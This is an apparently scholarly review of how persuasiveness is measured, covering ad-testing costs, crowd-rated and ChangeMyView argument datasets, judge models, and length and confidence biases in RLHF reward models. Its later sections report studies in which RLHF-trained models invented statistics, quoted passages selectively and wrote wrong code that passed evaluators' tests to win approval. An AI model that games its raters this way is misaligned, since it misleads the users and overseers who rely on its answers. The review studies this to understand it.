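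Together, the main features explained between 12% and 34% of the variation in effects on favourability, and between 0 and 39% for vote choice, after a correction in the errata. The 39% comes from the 2020 races below president, where it was hard to tell whether the advertisements differed in effect at all. That limits its use to a campaign, which also couldn't have known in advance which features would matter that year.

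The analysis is a limited test of the theories. Nobody randomized the features, so a pushy advertisement might also have had a better script. The archive contains only advertisements that campaigns thought worth producing, and the candidates were all Democrats. Nearly all the theories concern things that a research assistant can tick on a form, and a model that reads the whole script could pick up patterns that the form missed.

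The same inconsistency appears outside politics. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics, and found that differences between message designs are small and unreliable. For each choice they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of the next application should fall. A confidence interval is narrower because it only describes uncertainty about the average. Suppose that stories are more persuasive than statistics by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and that the true advantage varies between applications with a standard deviation of 0.2. With enough studies we could be sure that the average is positive, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so statistics would sometimes be more persuasive. The intervals that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated typically included both positive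 and negative values, even when the researchers specified the conditions under which a design should work in theory.

### The price of comparing two advertisements

Without a reliable rule, the alternative is to measure. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone will vote for a candidate, on which opinion splits evenly. The answers, scored 0 or 100, have a standard deviation of 50 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two advertisements at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people who must watch each one is

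n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 50² / d²

Detecting a difference of 1.5 points, roughly the typical gap between two of the 2018 advertisements, requires about 17,400 people per advertisement. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points, typical of the 2020 races below president, requires about 157,000. The number is nine times as large because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

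Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking people about their views before showing them the advertisement. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required sample falls to 1 − r² times its original size.

| Correlation with the earlier answer | People per advertisement, 1.5-point difference | People per advertisement, 0.5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17,400 | 157,000 |
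| 0.7 | 8,900 | 80,000 |
| 0.8 | 6,300 | 56,500 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 | 29,800 |

Asking twice may also shrink the effect. If the effect shrinks by 20%, the average reduction Jordan and colleagues found, the required sample grows by 56%. In the best case for the larger difference, it rises from 3,300 to about 5,200, which is still less than a third of the unadjusted number.

Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per person. At that price, reliably comparing two advertisements would cost about $87,000 for the larger difference and $785,000 for the smaller one. With a correlation of 0.9, the costs fall to about $17,000 and $149,000, which is still far too expensive for a developer who wants thousands of labelled pairs.

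The campaigns in the archive tested each advertisement on only a few hundred viewers, far too few to tell which advertisement in most pairs was more persuasive. Testing can still help, because a campaign only needs to do better on average than it would by choosing blindly. In the simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, which assume that an extra vote costs $200 without testing, campaigns did best by spending 10% to 13% of their media budgets on experiments. A campaign with $5 million gained about 15,200 votes by testing, beyond the 25,000 it would have gained otherwise. A campaign with $1 million gained only about 1,600 by testing.

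### Learning from many noisy labels

A developer training a reward model doesn't need to know reliably which advertisement in every pair is more persuasive either. Suppose we spread the 314,000 people needed to detect a half-point difference between two advertisements over 1,000 advertisements instead. Only 314 people see each one, so each estimated effect has a standard error of at least 2.8 points and is almost uninformative on its own. But if half of the advertisements cite a statistic and half do not, each half still has 157,000 viewers, so we can compare the two averages almost as precisely as we could have compared the two advertisements. Real differences among the advertisements within each half add only about 3% to the variance of this comparison, if those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

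Researchers can also use the same respondents to test whether testimonials or shorter scripts work, provided that these features don't always appear together. The results can apply to untested advertisements too. Comparing only two advertisements can't show which features work or how untested advertisements would perform, however many people respond, because any two advertisements differ in dozens of ways.

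*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 24 language models by pooling each model's messages. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, and the researchers measured its persuasiveness over all 30. They could learn which models were more persuasive without measuring any of the 720 messages precisely.

Pooling data reduces random errors but not systematic ones. A randomized experiment can misestimate the effect of any one message by several points, but these errors average out across many messages. If raters consistently overvalue long messages, however, a reward model trained on more of their ratings will reproduce that bias more precisely.

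A feature's effect also has to be reasonably stable for pooling to help. If statistics help in messages about drug prices and hurt in messages about abortion, averaging over both will hide the two effects. A flexible reward model can learn that the effect depends on the issue, but it needs enough respondents on each issue. The results from 2018 and 2020 suggest it would also need new data for new elections.

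### Why the top scorer is usually overrated

Noise causes a further problem when we pick a winner, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose that a campaign tests 20 advertisements whose true effects average 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.4, as in 2018, and that each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. This is what 625 viewers per advertisement would give on a yes-or-no question, ignoring noise in the control group, which shifts every score equally. The best estimate of an advertisement's true effect is then

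average effect + w × (its score − average effect), where w = 1.4² / (1.4² + 2²) = 0.33

In expectation, only a third of an advertisement's measured lead over the average is real. The top score among the 20 will be about 6.9 points on average, but the true effect of the winning advertisement will be about 3.8. The campaign still gains 1.5 points over a random choice.

The health workers message in the COVID-19 experiments lost its lead when tested again. Pink and colleagues suggest that its earlier success may have been a false positive, though they add that Americans' views of the pandemic may have hardened between the tests.

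Testing more advertisements makes the exaggeration worse. With 100 advertisements instead of 20, the expected top score rises by 1.6 points, to 8.4, but the winner's expected true effect rises by only 0.5, to 4.3. Likewise, when a developer uses a reward model with random errors to choose among replies, adding more replies raises the chosen reply's predicted score faster than its real persuasiveness.

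A campaign can correct for luck by shrinking the scores towards the average with the formula above, or by retesting the winning message on new people. Neither method corrects an error that raters share, because a new panel with the same taste for long messages would also score that message highly.

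## Argument datasets built from crowd ratings and from declared changes of view

A reward model needs labels for thousands of texts, and some public datasets of written arguments are that large. Some contain crowd ratings, where paid strangers judge which of two arguments is more convincing. Others contain declared changes of view, where readers on an internet forum report that a particular reply changed their minds. Researchers sometimes use both kinds together. *Persuasion Index* (2026), for example, applies one framework for analysing persuasion to both, and counts a reply that reportedly changed a reader's mind as the "winning" argument. Neither kind of dataset measures belief change, because there is no control group.

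### What crowd workers judge

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, built a widely used dataset of crowd ratings. They took arguments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites and paired each one with the other sampled arguments for the same side of the same question, such as whether physical education should be mandatory in schools. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each of the 16,927 pairs. Workers had to choose one argument or call the two equally convincing, and write a short reason. The project cost $5,520, or about 33 cents per pair, a tiny fraction of the cost of reliably comparing two political advertisements by experiment.

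The instructions told workers to be objective, to ignore whether the claim was true and to set aside their own position. Workers did not report whether an argument had changed their minds. About 66% had no view on the topic, 20% already agreed with the side being argued and 14% disagreed.

Other datasets are based on different questions. Annotators for *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) chose the text they themselves found more convincing. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), in which Gretz and colleagues present IBM's argument rankings, reviews several earlier definitions of quality. One earlier dataset gave its top score to arguments that readers can easily interpret, and another favored arguments that would be usable when spoken aloud. A model trained on scores for ease of interpretation would learn to write clearly, whether or not clear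 arguments persuade more people.

### How far the workers agreed

Habernal and Gurevych do not report a standard agreement statistic, because other researchers had disputed whether such statistics suit crowdsourced data. Instead they used MACE, a program that estimates each worker's reliability and infers the most probable label for each pair. In a pilot study, the highest-ranked worker on each pair matched the inferred label 93.5% of the time. This probably overstates how well workers agree in general, because it counts only the best worker for each pair, whose own vote helped determine the label. Workers also had trouble choosing, and about 22% of judgements were undecided in the version of the dataset used in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), which has one raw judgement per pair.

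The choices were fairly consistent, which matters for training because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each text a single score. Such a score only makes sense if an argument that beats B usually also beats whatever B beats. Habernal and Gurevych checked for loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. After they removed ties and the least certain labels, each topic had about 400 pairs left. They added these one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and discarded any pair that would create a loop. They discarded about 35 pairs per topic, or 9%.

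This leaves a cleaned set of 11,650 pairs, about 69% of the original. Most accuracy figures for this dataset come from the cleaned set, so they apply to pairs on which crowds had a clear preference.

### How well length predicts the choices

Workers mostly explained their choices by pointing to content. In a sample of 200 reasons examined by Habernal and Gurevych, workers often praised examples, facts, outside sources and clear logic. Habernal and Gurevych later split the reasons into about 70,000 units, which 776 workers labelled by type, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025). The most common explanation by far was that one argument had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning.

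Longer arguments have more room for details. In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) ranked the dataset's 1,052 arguments by length alone and found a rank correlation of .425 with the ranking derived from the crowd's choices. Two models that Habernal and Gurevych trained to predict the same ranking reached .402 and .354 on topics they had not been trained on. The better model used about 64,000 features of the text. Length still explains only about 18% of the variance in ranks.

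Potash and colleagues found this almost by accident. They had started with a measure called metric entropy, hoping that it would detect badly formed text:

metric entropy = Shannon entropy of the characters / number of characters

Shannon entropy is higher when a text's characters are harder to predict, and metric entropy is Shannon entropy divided by the text's length. Metric entropy had a correlation of .422 with the crowd's ranking, compared with .227 for Shannon entropy. Most of the predictive power therefore came from dividing by length, so length was then tested on its own.

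Another of their experiments may also have measured length. They scored arguments by similarity to Wikipedia articles, on the theory that factual, well-written arguments would resemble an encyclopedia. One version matched the crowd's choice in 76.3% of pairs using 30 articles about the debate topics, and in 76.4% using about 38,000 random articles. If the score measured factual support, the relevant articles should have worked better. (In a cruder version they did, by 74.2% to 73.1%.) The score adds up the similarity of every word without dividing by the number of words, so longer arguments tend to score higher.

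The most accurate model Potash and colleagues describe has an accuracy of 82.5% and ignores word order. It represents each argument as the sum of its word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words' meanings. Shuffling an argument's words into nonsense would leave its predicted rating unchanged, and an AI trained to maximize the model's ratings could exploit this weakness.

These results could mean that raters reward details, which take up space, rather than length itself. An experiment could separate the two by padding arguments with empty sentences, but in naturally written arguments they go together, so a reward model trained on those arguments may reward length even if the details earned the high ratings. The arguments were also all short, so the correlation is little evidence of whether a 600-word reply would do better than a 300-word one.

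These datasets provide much less evidence about confidence and fluency. Habernal and Gurevych's better model had features for spelling, readability and modal verbs such as "might" and "must", but they report only its overall accuracy, 78%. They do mention that it correctly treated arguments written entirely in capitals as less convincing.

### ChangeMyView and its deltas

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta (Δ), and a bot records the award. In 2016, Tan and colleagues collected a widely used dataset of 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments from the forum.

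A delta has some clear advantages over a crowd rating because it comes from a person who held the opposite view when the discussion began and had some reason to care about the subject. Habernal and Gurevych's workers mostly had no view on the topic and were paid to read the arguments.

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, summarise Tan and colleagues' findings. A model based on wording and style was effective at predicting which replies would win a delta, and the pattern of interaction between poster and challenger was also associated with success. The model performed poorly at predicting which posters would change their minds at all.

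Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, looked at the social purposes of comments on 13,504 political and social posts from this dataset. They used classifiers to detect nine purposes, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out similarity, meaning shared interests or outlooks. They then compared comments that won deltas with comments that did not, using the odds ratio:

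odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

where p is the share of delta-winning comments that serve a given purpose and q is the share of other comments that do. The odds of conveying knowledge were 84% higher among the delta winners, and the odds of expressing similarity were 58% higher. Longer comments are more likely to trigger the classifiers, so Dönmez and Falenska discounted the scores for length. The link between knowledge and deltas is therefore unlikely to be only a matter of longer comments winning.

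Comments also did better when they made the same kind of appeal as the original post, but only for three of the nine purposes (knowledge, similarity and power). Posters who argue from facts may be more open to facts. Posters may also like people who talk as they do.

### Can judge models pick the delta winner?

Judge models are even cheaper than crowd workers, and they agree with human raters to some extent. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5's ratings of persuasiveness correlated highly with people's. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), crowd workers chose between arguments that a language model had written to serve different social purposes. According to Dönmez and Falenska, people and models both gave their highest ratings to arguments that combined knowledge, trust, support and status, and people found knowledge especially compelling. But the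 workers saw only arguments that had already changed the opinion of another language model playing a sceptic, so the comparison can't show whether people would have liked the ones it rejected.

Hoang and colleagues tested judge models against deltas instead. For each post, they paired a reply that had won a delta with one that used similar vocabulary but had not. They used 3,456 posts for training and 807 for testing. Comparing two replies to the same post avoids the problem O'Keefe identified in health research, because an unusually open-minded poster cannot make one reply look better than the other.

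They tried three methods. In the simplest, a language model read the post and both replies and picked the more persuasive one. In the second, the language model rated each reply on eight qualities, such as how influential, interesting or truthful it seemed, and a regression used the ratings to predict the shift in belief. Hoang and colleagues had fitted this regression to Truth Wins, an existing dataset in which annotators had rated messages on similar qualities and stated their beliefs before and after reading them. The most complex method fed the ratings and the predicted shift into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and trained it on the deltas.

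| Language model | Picks the more persuasive reply | Predicted shift in belief | Random forest trained on deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 64.9% | 54.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 56.9% | 63.8% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 61.7% | 58.2% | 72.6% |

When simply asked, these judge models identified the delta winner in 57% to 65% of cases, where random guessing would be right half the time. This is close to O'Keefe's count, in which the higher-rated health message was the more effective one in 58% of pairs, although those outcomes came from experiments. The models in the table are old, and newer ones may do better. Part of the shortfall may also come from the deltas, since a reply can influence a poster without winning one.

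The 82% figure needs more caution. Hoang and colleagues write that the rating model received "a pair of comments (one labeled positive, one negative)", and it is unclear whether the model could see those labels. If it could, the labels may have led it to rate the winners higher. Gemma's rise from 57% to 82% on the same kind of comparison is large enough to make this a real concern.

If the ratings are sound, they give some idea of which qualities of a reply are associated with a delta. Hoang and colleagues shuffled each quality's scores at random and measured how much prediction accuracy fell. The most useful qualities were how influential and shareable a reply seemed and how interesting it would be if true. "Influential" is close to rated persuasiveness, so the judge models' ratings contained some information about deltas. Truthfulness was among the least useful. Hoang and colleagues suggest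 that comments on the forum may not vary much in truthfulness, in which case it could still matter elsewhere.

The ratings also depended on which model gave them. The highest correlation between two models' ratings was .64, for how positive a comment sounded. Correlations were weaker for how interesting a comment would be if true. No human ratings of the same comments were available to determine which model was right.

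None of these tests compares a judge model with measured belief change. They compare it with crowd ratings or with deltas.

### Why people misreport their own changes of mind

A delta is a declared change of view. Graham and Coppock compared declared change with experimental results in 20 cases, and it had the wrong sign in 12 of them. They attribute much of the error to response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. When a survey asks how some news changed their attitude, many people report their current attitude instead.

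In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Of those asked, 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations increased these voters' support for Moore. They think the voters meant that they supported him anyway.

They tested this explanation with Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator who had been accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, though, Republicans who read about the accusation supported him 2.01 points less on a seven-point scale than Republicans who had not, while Democrats' support was effectively unchanged (0.02 points higher). Democrats had little support to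 withdraw, and they seem to have used the direct question to say they disliked him.

If people report their attitude when asked how it changed, letting them state the attitude first should help. Graham and Coppock asked some respondents how likely they were to support Cornish before asking how the accusation had changed their support. Among Democrats, the share answering "more likely" minus the share answering "less likely" was −85 percentage points without the earlier question and −61 with it. Among Republicans, it was −5 without the question and −30 with it. The earlier question brought the two parties' answers closer together, but Democrats still reported the larger change. Across all the topics tested this way, stating the attitude first reduced the share of respondents reporting any change by 10 points.

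### The counterfactual question

Graham and Coppock propose a better question, which they call the counterfactual format. Respondents first give their current attitude. They then imagine that they had never learned the information and say how they would have answered in that case. The estimated effect on each person is

current attitude − imagined attitude without the information

This splits a hard task into two easier ones, although the second answer is still a guess. In the Cornish case, the format gave effects of −0.49 for Democrats and −1.07 for Republicans. Republicans had indeed moved more, but their actual movement was greater than estimated.

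Over the same 20 comparisons, the counterfactual format gave the wrong sign 3 times instead of 12. Its estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones in 6 cases. Graham and Coppock recommend it for events that people already know about, when researchers cannot form a control group. They still prefer an experiment where one is possible.

The article originally stated that, in all three cases with the wrong sign, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* corrects this to two of the three. The exception is the estimate of −0.49 for Democrats in the Cornish case, whose 95% interval runs from −0.71 to −0.27. That estimate may not be a real error either, because the experiment's own interval, −0.61 to 0.65, includes it. The other corrections, to two slightly misstated numbers and a pair of swapped column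 headings in an appendix, are minor and don't change the conclusion.

### What this means for deltas

Survey respondents are asked whether their minds changed, whereas ChangeMyView posters volunteer deltas and give each one to a particular comment. This may make deltas more reliable than survey answers. We can't tell from Graham and Coppock's experiments how often posters misreport.

Response substitution could still happen. A poster might award a delta to show that she admires a well-written reply, even if her view has hardly moved. The delta would then be closer to a rating. She would also find it hard to know what she would have thought without the reply, particularly if she had read a dozen others that day.

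Replies are also not randomly assigned. Posters decide which ones to read and how carefully, so a late reply may lose to a worse one that the poster saw first. A delta also counts a small concession the same as a complete reversal. As Hoang and colleagues point out, some people change their beliefs without acknowledging it.

### Do crowds and posters favour the same arguments?

Informative arguments seem to do better under both labels. Crowd workers said they preferred arguments with more facts and details, and comments that conveyed knowledge were more likely to win deltas. A model trained on either label would probably learn to include more facts, or at least more claims that look like facts, since Habernal and Gurevych told their workers not to judge truth and posters may not check what they read.

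Wording alone seems to predict crowd choices better than it predicts deltas. A simple model based on the presence of words and phrases identified the crowd's choice in 65% of Habernal and Gurevych's pairs, while one based on word frequencies identified the delta winner in 56.5% of Hoang and colleagues' pairs. This could mean that crowds respond more to the surface of a text. But the selection of pairs favored higher accuracy on crowd choices, because Habernal and Gurevych removed the pairs on which crowds disagreed, and Hoang and colleagues deliberately chose replies with similar wording.

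Dönmez and Falenska came closer to comparing the labels directly. They took 100 human comments that had won deltas and paired each with a GPT-3.5 reply to the same post. Three crowd workers read each pair and chose the reply more likely to change the poster's view. A majority chose GPT-3.5's reply in 83% of pairs, and the workers agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

In the larger set of replies to the forum's posts, the language models' replies differed from the delta winners in ways that might have been expected to make them less persuasive. Their odds of conveying knowledge were 47% lower, and their odds of expressing similarity were 39% lower. Nearly all of them expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second least common purpose among the delta winners. However, the crowd's preference for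 GPT-3.5 stayed about the same whether the human comment conveyed knowledge or trust, so these differences may not explain that preference.

The crowd may still have been right, since GPT-3.5's replies could not have earned a delta and might have changed more minds than the human comments did. The human comments may also have seemed less persuasive because the crowd read them out of context. Dönmez and Falenska counted all of a winner's earlier comments in the same thread as opinion-changing, so some of the 100 may have been only one step in a longer exchange.

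Workers here may also have chosen the reply they liked because they could not tell which one would change a stranger's mind. In 42 cases they agreed with one reply but not the other, and in 37 of those they chose the reply they agreed with, though they may have agreed with it because it was persuasive.

In a cleaner test, people would choose between two human replies to the same post, one with a delta and one without, as Hoang and colleagues asked their judge models to do. ChangeMyView also records upvotes and downvotes on each comment. These are free ratings from the forum's readers, so researchers could check whether the most popular reply is usually the one that receives the delta. They would need to adjust the vote counts, because a visible delta might itself attract votes.

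Annotators rated how influential each Truth Wins message was and stated their beliefs before and after reading it. Hoang and colleagues used these scores only to help predict deltas. If the messages were randomly assigned to annotators, researchers could also check whether those rated most influential on a topic were followed by the largest shifts in belief.

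## Language models trained on human approval

Language models are usually trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Unlike the people who wrote the arguments in these datasets, the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, so even a weak preference among raters, such as crowd workers' taste for longer arguments, can have a large effect on the text. Most of the judgements used in RLHF concern whether a reply is good or correct, and few concern whether it is persuasive. But a rater who can't check an answer has to judge it mainly by how convincing it looks.

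### Reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes them look better. It used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes a full set of tests (34 on average).

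For QuALITY, they trained the model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The general one was trained on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For APPS they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests. Its results correlated with an evaluator's verdicts at .59, almost as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (.63).

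People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The whole passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so they could only skim or search it. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

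| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators thought were probably right. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

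Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the general reward, it went from about 52% to about 50%, and 50% is what guessing would score (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

We can work out roughly where the extra approval went. If correctness stays the same, then, as shares of all outputs,

change in approved wrong outputs = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

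change in approved right outputs = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

With the task-specific reward, approved wrong outputs rose by 10.8 points and approved right outputs fell by 4.8. With the general reward, approved wrong outputs rose by 8.4 points and approved right outputs rose by 1.0. For APPS, approved wrong outputs rose by about 14 points and approved right outputs didn't change. With 250 questions, a change of a few points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training made right answers more convincing.

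Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more right answers, and their false-positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On QuALITY, this reward did not improve the explanations, which were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure".

### What the trained models wrote

Before training, the QuALITY model often undermined its own wrong answers. One argument began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B. After training, its arguments consistently supported one answer, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

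Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. It supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with quoted figures on what open access would add to the British and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues classify the figures as fabricated, but an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also quoted real parts of the passage selectively, which could fool evaluators who checked the quotations.

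On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test evaluators wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one example, evaluators recognized only the earlier model's program as wrong, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests.

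### A rating and a belief at once

Wen and colleagues trained models to earn high human ratings, or an imitation of them, but the outcome they measured is close to a stated belief. Evaluators reported how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that an output was right. An evaluator who chooses 100% for a wrong answer has given it the top rating and also formed a false belief.

The study also has some features of a persuasion experiment. Evaluators received questions at random and never saw the same question twice. However, nobody answered without seeing a model's argument, so we can compare the two versions' effects on belief, but we can't tell how far either moved people from the answer they would have reached alone.

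The case therefore does not cleanly separate rated persuasiveness from measured belief change. If anything, it suggests that training on ratings can produce text that changes beliefs. That may be because the two are almost the same here, as the evaluators had no earlier opinion about what a story said. They can differ more easily when the subject is a contested policy.

### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues reran Wen and colleagues' code and found serious problems. During training on QuALITY, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In their check, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so they could reward plausible arguments but could not reliably reward correct answers. In the rerun,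 the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages and a reward model that received no passage, accuracy stayed close to chance.

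Chandna and colleagues describe this last result as an absence of reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. But a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% may still be getting better at persuading people of wrong answers. Only a new study with human evaluators could settle this, and they did not run one. They also didn't retrain the models in the other two settings, though they found that the APPS code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

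Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies truncate texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates human raters who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but their evaluators did have the passage, and the original paper did not explain why they withheld it from the reward model.

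The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the reward model enough information to judge correctness. It matters less for persuasion, because a rater who reads an argument about drug prices usually can't check its statistics. A reward model trained on her ratings would have much the same weakness as the one that never received the story.

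### Length

The best-known measurements of length effects are in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Xu and colleagues. They applied RLHF to small Llama models using three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack, where votes on a technical forum served as ratings; and RLCD, where a language model wrote replies that were good or bad by design. Training made replies longer with all three.

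To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted replies from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. They then averaged the gain within each band and compared it with the total:

share not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred reply was the longer one | Correlation of reward with length |
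|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% | .72 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% | .55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% | .67 |

Longer replies accounted for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few replies from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, longer replies accounted for 85% of the gain. The Stack replies were already near the maximum length, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

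The WebGPT results show how training can magnify a weak preference. People preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at .72. Singhal and colleagues trace this to how the reward model learned. Its predictions had low confidence for most pairs. In most of the pairs where its confidence was high, it scored the longer answer higher, and many of these predictions were wrong.

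They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded replies for approaching a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting replies to those of the untrained model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. But picking the longest of eight replies from the untrained model did little better than chance on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those replies were longer than the ones from length training. The simulated raters were therefore not judging by length alone, and training for length probably also made the replies more descriptive.

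Experiments suggest that chatbots change people's beliefs more when they give more information, so raters' preference for longer replies may be a fault only to the extent that they also reward padding. Hosking and his colleagues found that crowd workers preferred longer replies until the text became repetitive.

### Attempts to correct for length

Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length bias, and none worked on every dataset. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the trained model wrote shorter replies than it had before training and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length at .62 after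 balancing.

Researchers can also correct for length when they compare two models' replies. They fit a regression to the raters' choices, with the difference in length as one of the variables, and use it to estimate how often each model would win if the replies were equally long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which this correction brought automated rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. The correction can stop a wordy model from looking better than it is, but the model will still learn to write at length unless developers also correct the training reward.

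Some newer reward models penalize wordy answers instead of favouring them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard. They gave each model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem (184 words on average) and a correct answer in either a concise version (171 words) or a wordy one (477 words). An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both cases. The oldest model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

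Some reward models still favour longer text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used pairs of short scenarios, about 14 words each, and found that every reward model it analysed favoured the longer one. Each extra token raised the odds that a scenario was preferred by 7% to 15%. The paired scenarios were nearly the same length, so this had little practical effect, and adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03. So we can't assume that a current reward model favours long text, or that it is neutral.

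### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They instructed language models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each reply contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

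| Tone | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones in exactly the wrong order. In cautious replies, they reported errors about 57% as often as the researchers did, but in authoritative replies, only 9% as often. Cautious replies probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their annotations are not a perfect standard, but the gap is large.

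More assertive replies also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of .68. The assertiveness score came from the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", so the correlation partly reflects a link between rated persuasiveness and rated quality. It doesn't show which causes which, because good answers may simply sound more confident.

The evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive is much weaker. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose replies got similar quality ratings. But the models also differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

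The preference for confident text persists in recent reward models. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and compared them with direct statements. All five reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five are public models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the private reward models that large AI companies use.

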